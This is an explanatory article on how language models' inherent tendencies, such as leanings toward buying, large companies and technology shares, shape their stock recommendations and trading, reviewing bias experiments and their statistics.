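# How a language model's inherent tendencies shape its stock recommendations and trading

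## What an inherent tendency is, and how it differs from the effect of a scenario

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions and follow instructions. Fund managers and analysts use them to summarise company reports and suggest shares, and some people let a model trade for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model ran each of 3,505 user-funded accounts, trading real cryptocurrency for three weeks.

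Two models given the same news about a company on the same day can still give different advice. An inherent tendency is a leaning in a model's choices that persists when an experimenter holds the evidence and the situation fixed, or that appears when neither gives a reason for it. The scenario is everything the model receives about the situation, including the market, prices, news, rules, its role and its goal. A scenario effect is a change in the model's choices caused by a change in the scenario. For example, a model that buys technology shares whatever the news is showing an inherent tendency, while one that buys them because the prompt contained three positive articles about computer chips is showing a scenario effect.

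Most of the leanings researchers have looked for concern types of company and styles of trading. A large-cap company is one whose shares have a high total market value. Momentum trading means buying what has recently risen, expecting it to keep rising. Contrarian trading means buying what has recently fallen, expecting it to recover. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. In a second trading system that Barton and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026, about 78% of the models' new positions were long, against about 60% for human traders on the same exchange. This could equally come from an inherent tendency to bet on rising prices, the instructions that users wrote, or the market data in the prompt, and the trades alone are not enough to tell which.

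### How a model comes to hold a view on a share

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The knowledge it stores in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is called parametric knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) contrasts this with the context that a prompt supplies, and notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with their parametric knowledge.

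A model's training text covers companies very unevenly. Toghrul Aghbabali, in CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), points out that analysts and reporters write mostly about large companies, and that heavy trading in a share generates more commentary about it. Outsiders can rarely count the mentions because most developers keep their training text private, but the OLMo models are an exception. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched all of OLMo's training text for 2,000 names, 400 of them organisations, and then asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular. For organisations, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking by number of mentions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The number of mentions also correlates with Wikipedia page views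 (0.73 for organisations), so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of what the model had read from that of how famous the organisation is.

A model can also use frequency as a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62, on logarithmic scales, between how often a country appears in the training text of an earlier OLMo model and how large the country is. A model that always guessed that the more frequently mentioned country was larger would therefore be right fairly often. Something similar may hold for companies, but a model may judge Apple the better known of two companies without rating its shares the better purchase. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, suspect that heavy coverage does turn into preference. Some evidence from another field suggests that it need not. *In Agents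 We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared models' preferences among news sources with the number of documents that mention a source alongside the phrase "journalistic standards", and the two rankings did not match. The counts came from public text collections that only stand in for the models' actual training data, so the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the link between coverage and preference but does not disprove it.

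A prior is, in effect, the model's belief about a company or a market before it reads the evidence in the prompt. It is narrower than parametric knowledge, which may include Boeing's accident record, order book and decades of quarterly results. The prior is the overall judgment of Boeing shares that results from this knowledge. An inherent tendency differs from a prior because it is a pattern in the model's choices and need not rest on any belief about the company. For example, a model might answer "buy" more readily than "sell" for every share.

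In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call this kind of general lean a decision prior. They shifted it by adding a constant to one of the many internal values a model computes as it reads, without changing the prompt. They tested this on five models with public weights. In Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the adjustment changed the verdict on both JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia from buy to sell, on identical evidence. One adjustment also moved the balance of buying and selling in the same direction across 427 companies, which looks more like a single general lean than 427 separate opinions. This is more telling than the two changed verdicts, because any tampering with a model will change some of its answers.

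Post-training follows pretraining. It teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, and it rewards certain kinds of advice. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 categories of brand in the autumn of 2026. The models named Nike when asked to name a running shoe, but picked Brooks when asked to recommend some and then pick one. The brand they picked differed from the brand they named in 26 of the 42 categories.

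Three series of open models come with a saved copy from each stage of training, so Parikh could look for when the switch happens. After pretraining, the models already leaned towards the recommended brand if the sentence they had to complete read like advice. Preference training, where a model learns which of two answers a judge rated higher, had a larger effect. It raised the probability of the recommended brand by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the training examples contained almost no brands.

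Parikh did not test shares. If they behave like running shoes, however, pretraining and preference training may have opposite effects on which shares a model recommends. Heavy coverage in the pretraining text should favour the market leader, but preference training mostly raised brands that the pretrained model was less likely to name. We therefore cannot predict a finished model's recommendations just by counting newspaper articles.

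The prompt supplies the rest, such as today's price, the news and the permitted actions. It may also contain a persona, which is a character or investor profile for the model to adopt. A persona is part of the scenario, even when it makes the model sound as if it has a personality. Its influence can extend further than its writer intended. In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), investor personas changed scores that were meant to be a neutral reading of the same company filing. A cautious persona may therefore alter what the model finds in a document as well as how much risk it recommends. *THEATRON* (2026), which tested personas over long series of decisions, reports that they changed what models did without reliably producing a consistent policy.

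A prompt without a persona is still a scenario, because even a bare question about which share to buy has a particular wording and a set of acceptable answers. Researchers can therefore only infer a tendency from the part of a model's behaviour that stays the same when the scenario changes.

### Separating the model from the scenario

A simple sum makes this more exact:

choice = average + model effect + scenario effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

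The overall average covers all the models and scenarios in the experiment. The model effect is the difference between one model's average and the overall average, and the scenario effect is the same difference for one scenario. The interaction is the difference between a model's average in a particular scenario and the sum of those three parts. Noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Psychologists use much the same arithmetic for people, and *Personas Are Not People* (2026) draws on that work when it describes behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise.

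Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models divide a client's money between shares and cash, and that noise is zero.

| Percentage in shares | Calm market | Turbulent market |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 |
| Model B, first case | 40 | 20 |
| Model B, second case | 40 | 60 |

In the first case the overall average is 45. Model A is 15 points above it and model B 15 below, while the calm market adds 10 points and the turbulent one subtracts 10. Adding these parts gives every figure exactly (45 + 15 + 10 = 70 for model A in the calm market), so there is no interaction between model and market. Model A holds 30 points more in shares than model B in both markets, so it is fair to call A bolder by that amount.

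If model B instead puts 60% in shares when the market is turbulent, the overall average rises to 55, with A averaging 5 points above it and B 5 below. The scenario effect is zero, even though each model moves by 20 points when the market changes, because A cuts its holding by as much as B raises its own. The remaining 10 points in each cell, positive or negative, are interaction. A holds 30 points more than B in the calm market and 10 points less in the turbulent one. The average gap of +10 matches neither market, so no single number describes the "inherent" difference between the two models. A researcher who tested only the calm market would still have reported a large inherent difference.

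*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models' tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains depended strongly on context, including the price the model had paid for a share and the share's all-time high or low.

Noise is a separate problem, and in trading it can be very large. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) found that the same model with the same price data produced different sequences of trades from one run to the next, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from its choice of words. Barton and colleagues replayed frozen market situations three times each at a temperature of 0.6 and required the models to trade. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in roughly 90 to 95%. One answer from a model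 that varies this much is almost no evidence of a tendency, though many answers may still show a clear one, for instance if the asset keeps changing but the position is nearly always long.

With enough repeats, a researcher can measure how much of the variation each term accounts for. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 models from late 2025. Each model was asked to think up uses for a plastic bottle, using ten different prompts run 100 times each. For the originality of the ideas, the model accounted for 41% of the variation, the prompt for 36%, their interaction for 12% and noise for 11%. For the number of ideas in the same runs, the prompt's share fell to 4% and noise rose to 34%.

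There appears to be no full split of this sort for share recommendations by models of late 2026. The nearest thing in finance is *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), in which seven models of late 2025 scored 1,946 earnings calls, the conferences at which managers answer analysts' questions. Averaged over thirteen measures, differences between the calls explained 34% of the variation in scores, and stable differences between the models explained 33%. The remaining 32% combines noise with interactions between model and call. The models largely agreed on sentiment, where the calls explained 74% of the variation, but much less on a company's integrity, where the calls explained only 13%. Newer models disagreed less, but some disagreement remained. The models therefore already differ in how they read a text, a step before any decision to buy.

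Such percentages depend on the experiment as much as on the models. The scenario effect will be small if a researcher tries ten nearly identical prompts, and large if the prompts describe a boom and a crash. Noise also distorts comparisons between models, and *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) retracts one of its inferences for this reason. A Llama model's answers were spread four to seven times as widely as a GPT model's, so the prompt would explain a smaller share of the variation in Llama's answers even if it shifted both models' answers equally far.

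In trading systems, software creates much of the scenario. The language model in such a system is called the backbone model, and the tools, memory and rules around it determine what it reads. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied both the backbone and the surrounding system over two months of live trading. They found that changing the surrounding system altered results more than changing the backbone did. The backbones they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

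In a more recent and more precise example, Barton and colleagues showed models a list of the three assets that had risen most. The models bought the third-ranked asset, the last on the list, 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth-ranked asset, although the two were in much the same market state. Part of what might look like a momentum tendency from the purchases alone therefore came from the length of the list.

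### When a tendency counts as a distortion

A tendency is a distortion only relative to some standard. For example, putting 70% of a client's money in shares is too risky if the client needs the money next year, but somewhat too cautious if the client is 25 and saving for retirement. Research on language models as investors uses four standards.

A model's decisions can be compared with the evidence it is given. If a prompt contains equally strong reasons to buy and to sell, and the model nearly always buys, the evidence doesn't explain that preference. Park and colleagues define neutrality as equal numbers of buy and sell decisions on balanced evidence, but they add that this is not a universal ideal, since the right stance depends on the investor's mandate and on market conditions. Shares have also generally risen over the long run, so a slight lean towards buying when the evidence is tied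 could be sensible.

Advice can also be judged by whether it follows the client's instructions. Lee and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants to invest in energy and a model whose own preference for technology overrides the request. The advice fails this test even if technology shares then do better.

Researchers can compare a model's returns with those of a market index, which tracks the prices of a large group of shares, but they often use a simpler benchmark, such as holding one asset throughout or dividing the money equally among assets. Whether the model beats the benchmark can depend on the measure used. In the live trading of Qian and colleagues, a simple system built on GPT-4.1 made 40.8% on Tesla shares, less than the 46.9% from buying and holding them, but it had a higher Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to the size of the swings. The result can depend even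 more on the period. In *PortBench* (2026), models beat equal division in 90% of cases in 2015–16 and in none in 2022.

The last standard is a share's known true value, which exists only in artificial markets, where the experimenter decides what a share will pay. If a share is certain to pay one dollar in each of ten rounds and then expires, it is worth ten dollars at the start and four dollars when four rounds remain, ignoring interest. A model that buys it for fifteen dollars at the start will lose money if it holds the share to the end, and can profit only by selling it for even more.

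## Buy or sell when the evidence is evenly balanced

*Your AI, Not Your View*, by Lee and colleagues, tested models for inherent tendencies by giving them equally strong reasons to buy and to sell a share and making them choose. It used 427 companies from the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 24B. All six date from the first half of 2025 and are old by the standards of late 2026.

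Lee and colleagues had a language model invent the evidence, so the tested models could not already know it. Each argument had to predict a price move of exactly 5%. The prompt for Diamondback Energy, an oil producer, gave two reasons for the price to rise, a new wastewater-handling venture and a valuation moving closer to that of similar companies. It also gave two reasons for the price to fall, disappointing wells and limited protection against a drop in the oil price. The predicted moves cancel exactly, but in the response printed in the paper, the model answered "buy" and explained that "the net effect is positive".

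Each model faced ten such trials per share, with the arguments in random order so that a habit of favouring whatever came first would average out. The bias score for a share is

bias score = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

Eight decisions to buy and two to sell give (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A model that always buys scores 1, one that always sells scores −1, and an even split scores 0. The score for a single share means little, because a model that decided by coin toss would score at least 0.6 or at most −0.6 on about 11% of shares. Averages over dozens of companies are much more reliable.

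### Which shares the models preferred

The average score for technology shares ranged from 0.13 for GPT-4.1 (56 or 57 purchases in 100 decisions) to 0.92 for DeepSeek-V3 (96 purchases). These scores include any general tendency to buy. If a model scored 0.92 on technology and 0.85 on every other sector, it would have a strong tendency to buy shares in general and only a slight preference for technology. The size of the preference is the gap between sectors. Lee and colleagues compared sectors and report that most of the models preferred technology.

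Scores also fell as companies got smaller. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the heavier coverage of large companies. This is plausible, but the balanced test cannot confirm it because it measures the lean, not its cause. The test also covers a narrow range of sizes. Even the smallest members of the S&P 500 are worth billions of dollars, so the result may not extend to much smaller companies.

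The findings depended on how Lee and colleagues defined the score. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, measured the strength of a preference but not its direction. A model that sold energy shares nine times out of ten would have received the same score as one that bought them nine times out of ten. With that score, they found no common pattern across sectors, but reported that the models shared a preference for large companies and contrarian trading. Once the score included direction, most models showed a preference for technology.

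The sign matters for company size too. Without it, a higher score for large companies shows only that a model's decisions about them were more lopsided, which could mean more consistent selling. An unsigned score also exaggerates how lopsided the decisions are. If a researcher calculates it for each share from ten trials and then averages across shares, a model that chooses buy or sell with equal probability will score about 0.25 instead of 0. The signed results are therefore more reliable.

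Real documents produce a different ranking of sectors. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor to the model that scored 0.92 on technology, read 3,575 company filings under various investor personas. Its scores were highest for real estate and, under every persona but one, lowest for energy. Real filings contain both good and bad news, and energy companies may have had more of the bad, so this does not refute the technology result. But it suggests that a preference measured with invented arguments poorly predicts how a model will rank sectors from real documents.

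Lee and colleagues tested trading styles differently, because a style can itself provide a reason to buy or sell. Each prompt contained a momentum argument and an opposing contrarian one, both predicting a 5% move. Each style supported buying in half of the trials and selling in the other half, so a general tendency to buy would favour neither. All six models followed the contrarian argument more often than the momentum one. Qwen3-235B followed it about 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 51%.

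This result should be treated with caution for statistical reasons, and it also seems to contradict the momentum-heavy portfolios that models build when asked an open question. Mistral's gap between the two styles (0.31) was not statistically significant, while Llama's slightly smaller gap (0.29) was highly significant. That should not happen if both models gave similar numbers of usable answers. Under a simple chi-square test, the published p-value for Qwen, the most contrarian model, would correspond to only about ten decisions. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, though the lean of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama looks real.

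The other reason is the wording of the arguments. In the printed example for Apple, the momentum argument is that the price has fallen below its average and will keep falling. The contrarian argument is that the pessimism about this fall is overdone and the price will recover. Only the contrarian argument includes a rebuttal of the other side, so a reader with no view on trading styles might find it more persuasive. If many of the pairs were like this, the wording would explain part of the contrarian lean.

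### Do models ignore evidence against their preference?

Real evidence is rarely tied, so a preference that decides only perfect ties would do little harm. Lee and colleagues therefore gave a model more arguments against its preference on a stock than for it, and measured the flip rate, the proportion of cases in which the model's decision reversed.

The models flipped nearly every decision when the prompt contained only opposing arguments. They flipped far less often when it also contained some supporting arguments, even though the opposing arguments were always in the majority. In one example, a model that preferred to buy the oil-services company Halliburton read one argument for buying and two against, each worth 5%, and still bought. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had strong preferences, flipped least often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped more.

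A second experiment gave models equal numbers of momentum and contrarian arguments, but the predicted move was 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points larger in the argument opposing the model's preference. Even with the largest increase, most models changed their decision in fewer than 60% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had almost no preference to begin with, changed its decision most often.

Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. The idea comes from research on knowledge conflict, the clash between what a model learned in training and what is in its prompt. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 factual questions without any evidence. They then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer, for instance that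 Jeff Dean, not Demis Hassabis, was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. The models mostly accepted such a passage when it was the only evidence, but tended to return to their original answer when they were also given a passage supporting it. Those models are now outdated, but Lee and colleagues found the same contrast with shares two years later.

The contrast alone does not establish confirmation bias, as we can see by writing the decision in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a probability of 73% has log-odds of 1, and a probability of 88% has log-odds of 2. On this scale, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, becomes addition. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*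 (2026) uses this form to update a model's forecasts one piece of evidence at a time.

Let L be the model's log-odds, before it reads any argument, that buying is right. This is its prior. Let each argument have the weight w, which we add if the argument favours buying and subtract if it favours selling. After two arguments for and three against, the log-odds are

L + 2w − 3w = L − w

The model still prefers to buy whenever L is larger than w. The following figures, invented for illustration, use L = 2 and w = 1.

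| Arguments for buying | Arguments against | Log-odds | Probability that buying is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 27% |

This imaginary model sells when it sees only three opposing arguments, but buys when it also sees two supporting ones. It would appear stubborn in a flip test, even though it has given every argument its full weight and become less confident exactly as it should. The same reasoning applies to the results of Xie and colleagues. If one passage supports the remembered answer and another of equal weight opposes it, the result is L + w − w = L, so a rational reader would also return to its initial belief.

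The same objection applies to the experiment with larger predicted moves. A claim that a share will fall by 15% should outweigh a claim that it will rise by 5% if both are equally believable. But a single invented event that moves a large company's price by 15% is less plausible than one that moves it by 5%, so the first claim need not get three times the weight of the second.

Lee and colleagues also measured two of the models' uncertainty using entropy, which for a choice between two options is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. With balanced evidence, GPT-4.1 had high entropy and DeepSeek-V3 had very low entropy. When opposing arguments outnumbered supporting ones, the pattern reversed, with DeepSeek-V3 becoming less certain and GPT-4.1 more certain. They compare DeepSeek-V3's state to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict their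 beliefs.

Log-odds explain the reversal without any such conflict. Suppose that the additional opposing evidence lowers the log-odds L by 2, and that one model starts at L = 3 and the other at L = 0.2. The first model moves from 3 to 1, towards an even chance, and its entropy rises from 0.28 to 0.84. The second moves from 0.2 to −1.8, away from an even chance, and its entropy falls from 0.99 to 0.59, although both models responded equally to the evidence. The result is also some evidence against the claim that DeepSeek-V3 ignored the opposing arguments, because ignored arguments would not have made it less certain.

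An L of 2 means the model assigns an 88% probability to a share being a good purchase before it reads anything about the share's current situation. This is hard to defend for large companies, whose prices already reflect most of what is publicly known. Whether the model has a wrong prior or discounts evidence against its preference matters mainly for the remedy. A wrong prior calls for correcting by a constant amount, while a model that discounts evidence needs to learn to weigh it differently.

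### What would show that evidence is being discounted

A model would show real confirmation bias if the weight it gave an argument depended on whether the argument supported the side it already preferred. If an argument for selling moves a model's log-odds by 1 when the model has no preference, but by only 0.4 when it prefers to buy, the model is discounting the argument. Asking the model to state its weights would not settle whether it is biased. When *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had a model estimate such weights in a single step, the estimates were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

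Researchers can instead compare prompts that should have equal effects if the model adds up constant weights. One opposing argument leaves L − w, and so do two arguments for and three against. A model that sells in the first case and buys in the second is not adding constant weights. It may be giving the supporting arguments more weight, or it may be judging by the proportion of negative arguments, which is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second. The arguments must also be independent. If two of them describe the same fall in profits, a careful reader would give the second one less weight.

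The closest thing to such a test for shares comes from Park and colleagues, who overlap with the team behind the original experiment. In August 2026 they reported a repeat of the balanced test on the same 427 companies. They also varied the mixture of four arguments from all negative to all positive, and fitted the bias scores of their five models with the curve

bias score = tanh(k(x − δ))

Here x is the balance of the evidence, δ is the balance at which a model buys and sells equally often, and k is how strongly it responds to a change in the evidence. In log-odds this curve is the straight line 2k(x − δ), so each additional argument shifts the log-odds by the same amount whichever side it supports. When the evidence is balanced (x = 0), the log-odds are −2kδ, which is an estimate of L.

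| Model | Bias score, balanced evidence | Estimated L | Response to evidence (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.623 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | 0.13 | 1.56 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.000 | −0.02 | 2.82 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.029 | −0.06 | 1.90 |

The curve explained more than 99.8% of the variation for all five models. A strong prior did not mean a weak response to evidence. Llama had the strongest prior but responded more than Mistral, which had almost no prior. When Park and colleagues removed the priors of Qwen and Llama by adjusting one internal value, k hardly changed.

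We can use these figures to predict the results of a flip test. If x is the number of positive arguments minus the number of negative ones, divided by four, then each argument adds or subtracts k/2, which is 0.90 for Qwen3-8B. With two arguments for and three against, the total would be 1.25 − 0.90 = 0.35, and the model would still buy about 59% of the time. With four negative arguments and no positive ones, the total would be about −2.4, and it would buy about 9% of the time. Lee and colleagues describe this pattern as confirmation bias, though the model's fitted response treats both kinds of argument alike.

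These results make the simpler explanation more likely, but they do not prove it. The curve averages over 427 companies, so it could hide discounting on the few shares a model has the strongest views about. Every prompt had four arguments, so the experiment cannot distinguish adding from judging by proportions. It also did not include four of the six original models, among them DeepSeek-V3.

Another test can be used without knowing how much weight an argument deserves. A rational reader cannot predict which way its own opinion will move, because if it expected to become more optimistic, it should already be more optimistic. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a measurement by checking whether a model's opinion at the start of its reasoning predicted how that opinion had changed by the end. A positive relationship means that the model tends to become more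 convinced of its initial view as it reasons. The study found this widely in models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, on forecasts of events, contested opinions and the acceptance of research papers.

They did not test shares, and their method would not work on the flip experiments as they stand. The rule applies only to evidence that has not been selected. In the flip experiments, the experimenter chooses evidence that opposes the model's view, which should push its opinion in a predictable direction. A test on shares would need to use an unselected mix of real news and record the model's opinion before and after it reads the news.

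A model may also underweight all evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all the models tested changed their beliefs by less than the rule required. That would also lower the flip rate, even if a model weighed arguments for and against its preferred view equally. Other evidence shows that models can be swayed too easily. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models agreed with analysts' ratings significantly more often when the ratings appeared in the text they read, and the experiments included fake opinions. A model that resists arguments may well still follow a stated rating.

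If a model chooses what to read, its prior can distort a decision even when it weighs each argument fairly. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the names of 417 companies and let it search each one's latest earnings call. The model wrote four queries, saw the opening words of ten passages and picked four to read in full. Moving its prior from strongly positive to neutral raised the emphasis on bad news by 88% in the queries and by 41% in the passages it opened. This selective reading is closer to the usual meaning of confirmation bias than the behavior in the flip tests, where the experimenter chose the evidence.

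### How balanced the evidence is

The test depends on the arguments being equally strong, which a matching 5% does not guarantee. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine OpenAI models judged identical financial information differently depending on whether the wording was positive or negative. The effect was strongest for falls in a portfolio's value and for client retention. Similarly, a venture that "successfully" cuts costs might influence a model more than a problem with a well, even if their effects are equal and opposite.

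Lee and colleagues used one language model to write all the arguments, which they list as a limitation. If that model wrote better reasons for buying technology shares than tobacco shares, all the tested models might appear to prefer technology. Their agreement would then be a scenario effect caused by the model that wrote the evidence.

Removing the company's name partly tests whether a lean comes from the model's prior about that company, because it hides the company without changing the strength of the arguments. When Park and colleagues did this, Llama's score fell from 0.623 to 0.003, so its lean towards buying seems to depend on knowing which company it is judging. Qwen3-8B still scored 0.401, so most of its lean is either a general readiness to buy or a response to slightly stronger arguments for buying. Mistral's score rose from −0.029 to 0.650.

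Mistral's result makes it hard to call the model neutral. The prompt that hid the name also told the model to judge only by the evidence, so the change in wording may explain the result. Other instructions had similarly erratic effects. When Park and colleagues told Mistral that earlier tests had found no strong tendency in its decisions and asked it to weigh both sides evenly, its score rose to 1.000, meaning that it bought every time. When they told Llama that it favoured buying, its score fell to −0.546, well past neutral. A model's score on a balanced test therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a score near zero may not stay there if the prompt is reworded.

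The prompt also rules out holding the share, which is the most sensible response to tied evidence. In the version that Park and colleagues print, the model must choose "buy" or "sell" according to which way the evidence leans, even though the evidence is balanced. Forcing a choice can make a slight preference look strong. Because Park and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, a 52% probability of buying becomes a purchase every time the same prompt appears. Varying the arguments and their order reduces this effect but does not remove it. A high bias score therefore shows that a model's preference is consistent, but the preference may be slight. DeepSeek-V3's low entropy suggests that its preference was more than slight.

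Models that reason before they answer are harder to test this way. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model can add up the percentages, find that they cancel, and treat the question as arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1-14B, the only model in the newer experiment that writes out long reasoning, did score close to zero. But in its reasoning about Exxon Mobil, it wrote "I'm a bit torn because the positive and negative points are balanced", then bought on the ground that the earnings looked solid. A model can therefore recognize the balance and still favor one side, though recognizing it may make the lean smaller or less regular. A test with real documents, which don't come with percentages to add up, would be more informative about reasoning models.

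No one appears to have published a repeat of the full test on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the results still hold. The newer experiment includes Gemma 4, but all the models in it are fairly small. LinqAlpha, a New York company that employs some of the researchers, hosts a public leaderboard of test results for a broader set of models. Park and colleagues consulted it on 30 July 2026 and report that Mistral Small 24B, a model from January 2025, had the lowest bias score among the open models listed. The leaderboard they saw could not have included the models released this autumn.

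### Comparing companies by name alone

A researcher can also leave out the evidence instead of balancing it. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, gave four Qwen models two company names at a time and asked which was the better company to invest in. They used every possible pair from about 150 American companies, roughly 11,000 pairs in all, and presented each pair in both orders and three times over. The prompts contained no arguments for either company, so the models could base their choices only on what they had learned in training and on the wording of the question.

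Dimino and colleagues did not just count wins. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and they used the probabilities of the two stock-market symbols that the model could give as its answer:

confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives A's symbol a probability of 0.6 and B's a probability of 0.2, its confidence in A is 0.75. This measure picks up slight preferences that a forced choice would hide or exaggerate. But a symbol may be more probable merely because it is common in the training text, so the measure mixes preference for a company as an investment and familiarity with its symbol.

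All four models were more confident in larger companies, with correlations between confidence and market value of 0.45 to 0.50. When companies were ranked on each measure, however, the correlation for Qwen3-8B was only 0.24 and not statistically significant, which suggests that a few giant companies produced much of the effect in that model. The rank correlation for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.59, so its preference for larger companies extended further down the size ranking.

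The models were also more confident in technology and communication companies than in energy companies and makers of everyday goods, and more confident in software than in tobacco, packaged food or hotels. A company's sector explained 16 to 31% of the variation in confidence, and its narrower industry explained 52 to 67%. But with 27 industries and only a few companies in most of them, the published statistics imply that even a random grouping would explain about 40%, so the industry effect is smaller than these figures suggest, though some of it remains.

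Dimino and colleagues then replaced the general question with nine specific ones, such as which company was better for its dividends, its growth or its low risk. These should often have different answers, because fast-growing companies tend to pay small dividends. Yet a model's average confidence in a company changed very little between questions. For Qwen3-8B, the typical variation for industrial companies was about 0.06 in log-odds, or less than two percentage points around an even chance. Confidence varied most for technology companies in three of the four models. Each model seems to have applied the same overall rating of a company to every question.

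The answers show some signs of real financial knowledge. When the question was about financial fundamentals, confidence correlated at 0.50 to 0.57 with free cash flow, the money a company has left after its running costs and investments. But free cash flow in dollars is largely a measure of size. Return on assets, which compares profit with the size of the company, is a better test, and its correlations with confidence were 0.32 and 0.34 for the two Qwen3 models. When the question was about growth, confidence had close to zero correlation with actual earnings growth, although companies' rankings on the two measures agreed weakly.

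This experiment supports the size and technology results of Lee and colleagues without using invented arguments, so it is less likely that both preferences came from the way those arguments were written. However, the question of which company is the better investment has no neutral answer. Someone who prefers a large, profitable company when told nothing else, not even the share price, may be making a reasonable guess. All four models also come from one developer and date from 2024 and 2025, so their agreement could reflect shared training data.

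## Recommendations in answer to open requests

People who ask a chatbot what to buy usually ask an open question, without naming two companies or supplying a balanced set of arguments. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that over half of adults in the United States and Britain have used a language model for personal financial guidance. An open question lets the model choose which companies to consider and whether to recommend shares at all. The model's tendencies can therefore affect more of the answer than in a forced choice between "buy" and "sell", but it is also harder to say what an unbiased answer would look like.

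### The same few companies

In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 16,200 open requests for investment recommendations. Each prompt could mention the user's budget, investment period, risk tolerance, the state of the market and a preferred category of investment. Real users often leave such details out, so the prompts covered every combination, including none of them. Most prompts asked for shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies or savings accounts, and 450 asked for a portfolio spread across these. Each model answered each prompt five times. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all date from 2024 or earlier.

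Microsoft was one of the three shares to which each model allocated the most money. Apple was in the top two for all seven models except Llama 3.1. Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of the money it allocated to shares into Apple. GPT-4o named an average of 3.5 shares per answer, and Microsoft made up 23% of the shares it named, so Microsoft appeared in about 83% of its answers. The models kept recommending these shares as the budget, the market and the user's appetite for risk varied, so this preference fits the definition of an inherent tendency fairly well. The models agreed much less about other shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different shares and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, and no two models' lists overlapped by more than 39%.

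Zhi and colleagues measured how concentrated the recommendations were with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of incomes. We sort the n products from the least to the most recommended, and let xᵢ be the number of recommendations for product i, or the money allocated to it. Then

Gini index = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

Suppose a model makes 20 recommendations across four shares, naming them 1, 1, 1 and 17 times. The multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is −3 − 1 + 1 + 51 = 48. The denominator is 4 × 20 = 80, and the index is 0.6. If the model had named each share five times, the index would be 0.

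The seven models' index, measured by money, averaged 0.94 across the four kinds of product and 0.95 for shares. The maximum is 1, but these figures are hard to interpret, partly because the index only counts products that a model has named at least once. A model that answered "Apple" to every request would score 0, meaning perfect equality, because its list would contain only one product. A model that named Apple and Microsoft 45 times each and ten other shares once each would score 0.73, although its advice would be more varied.

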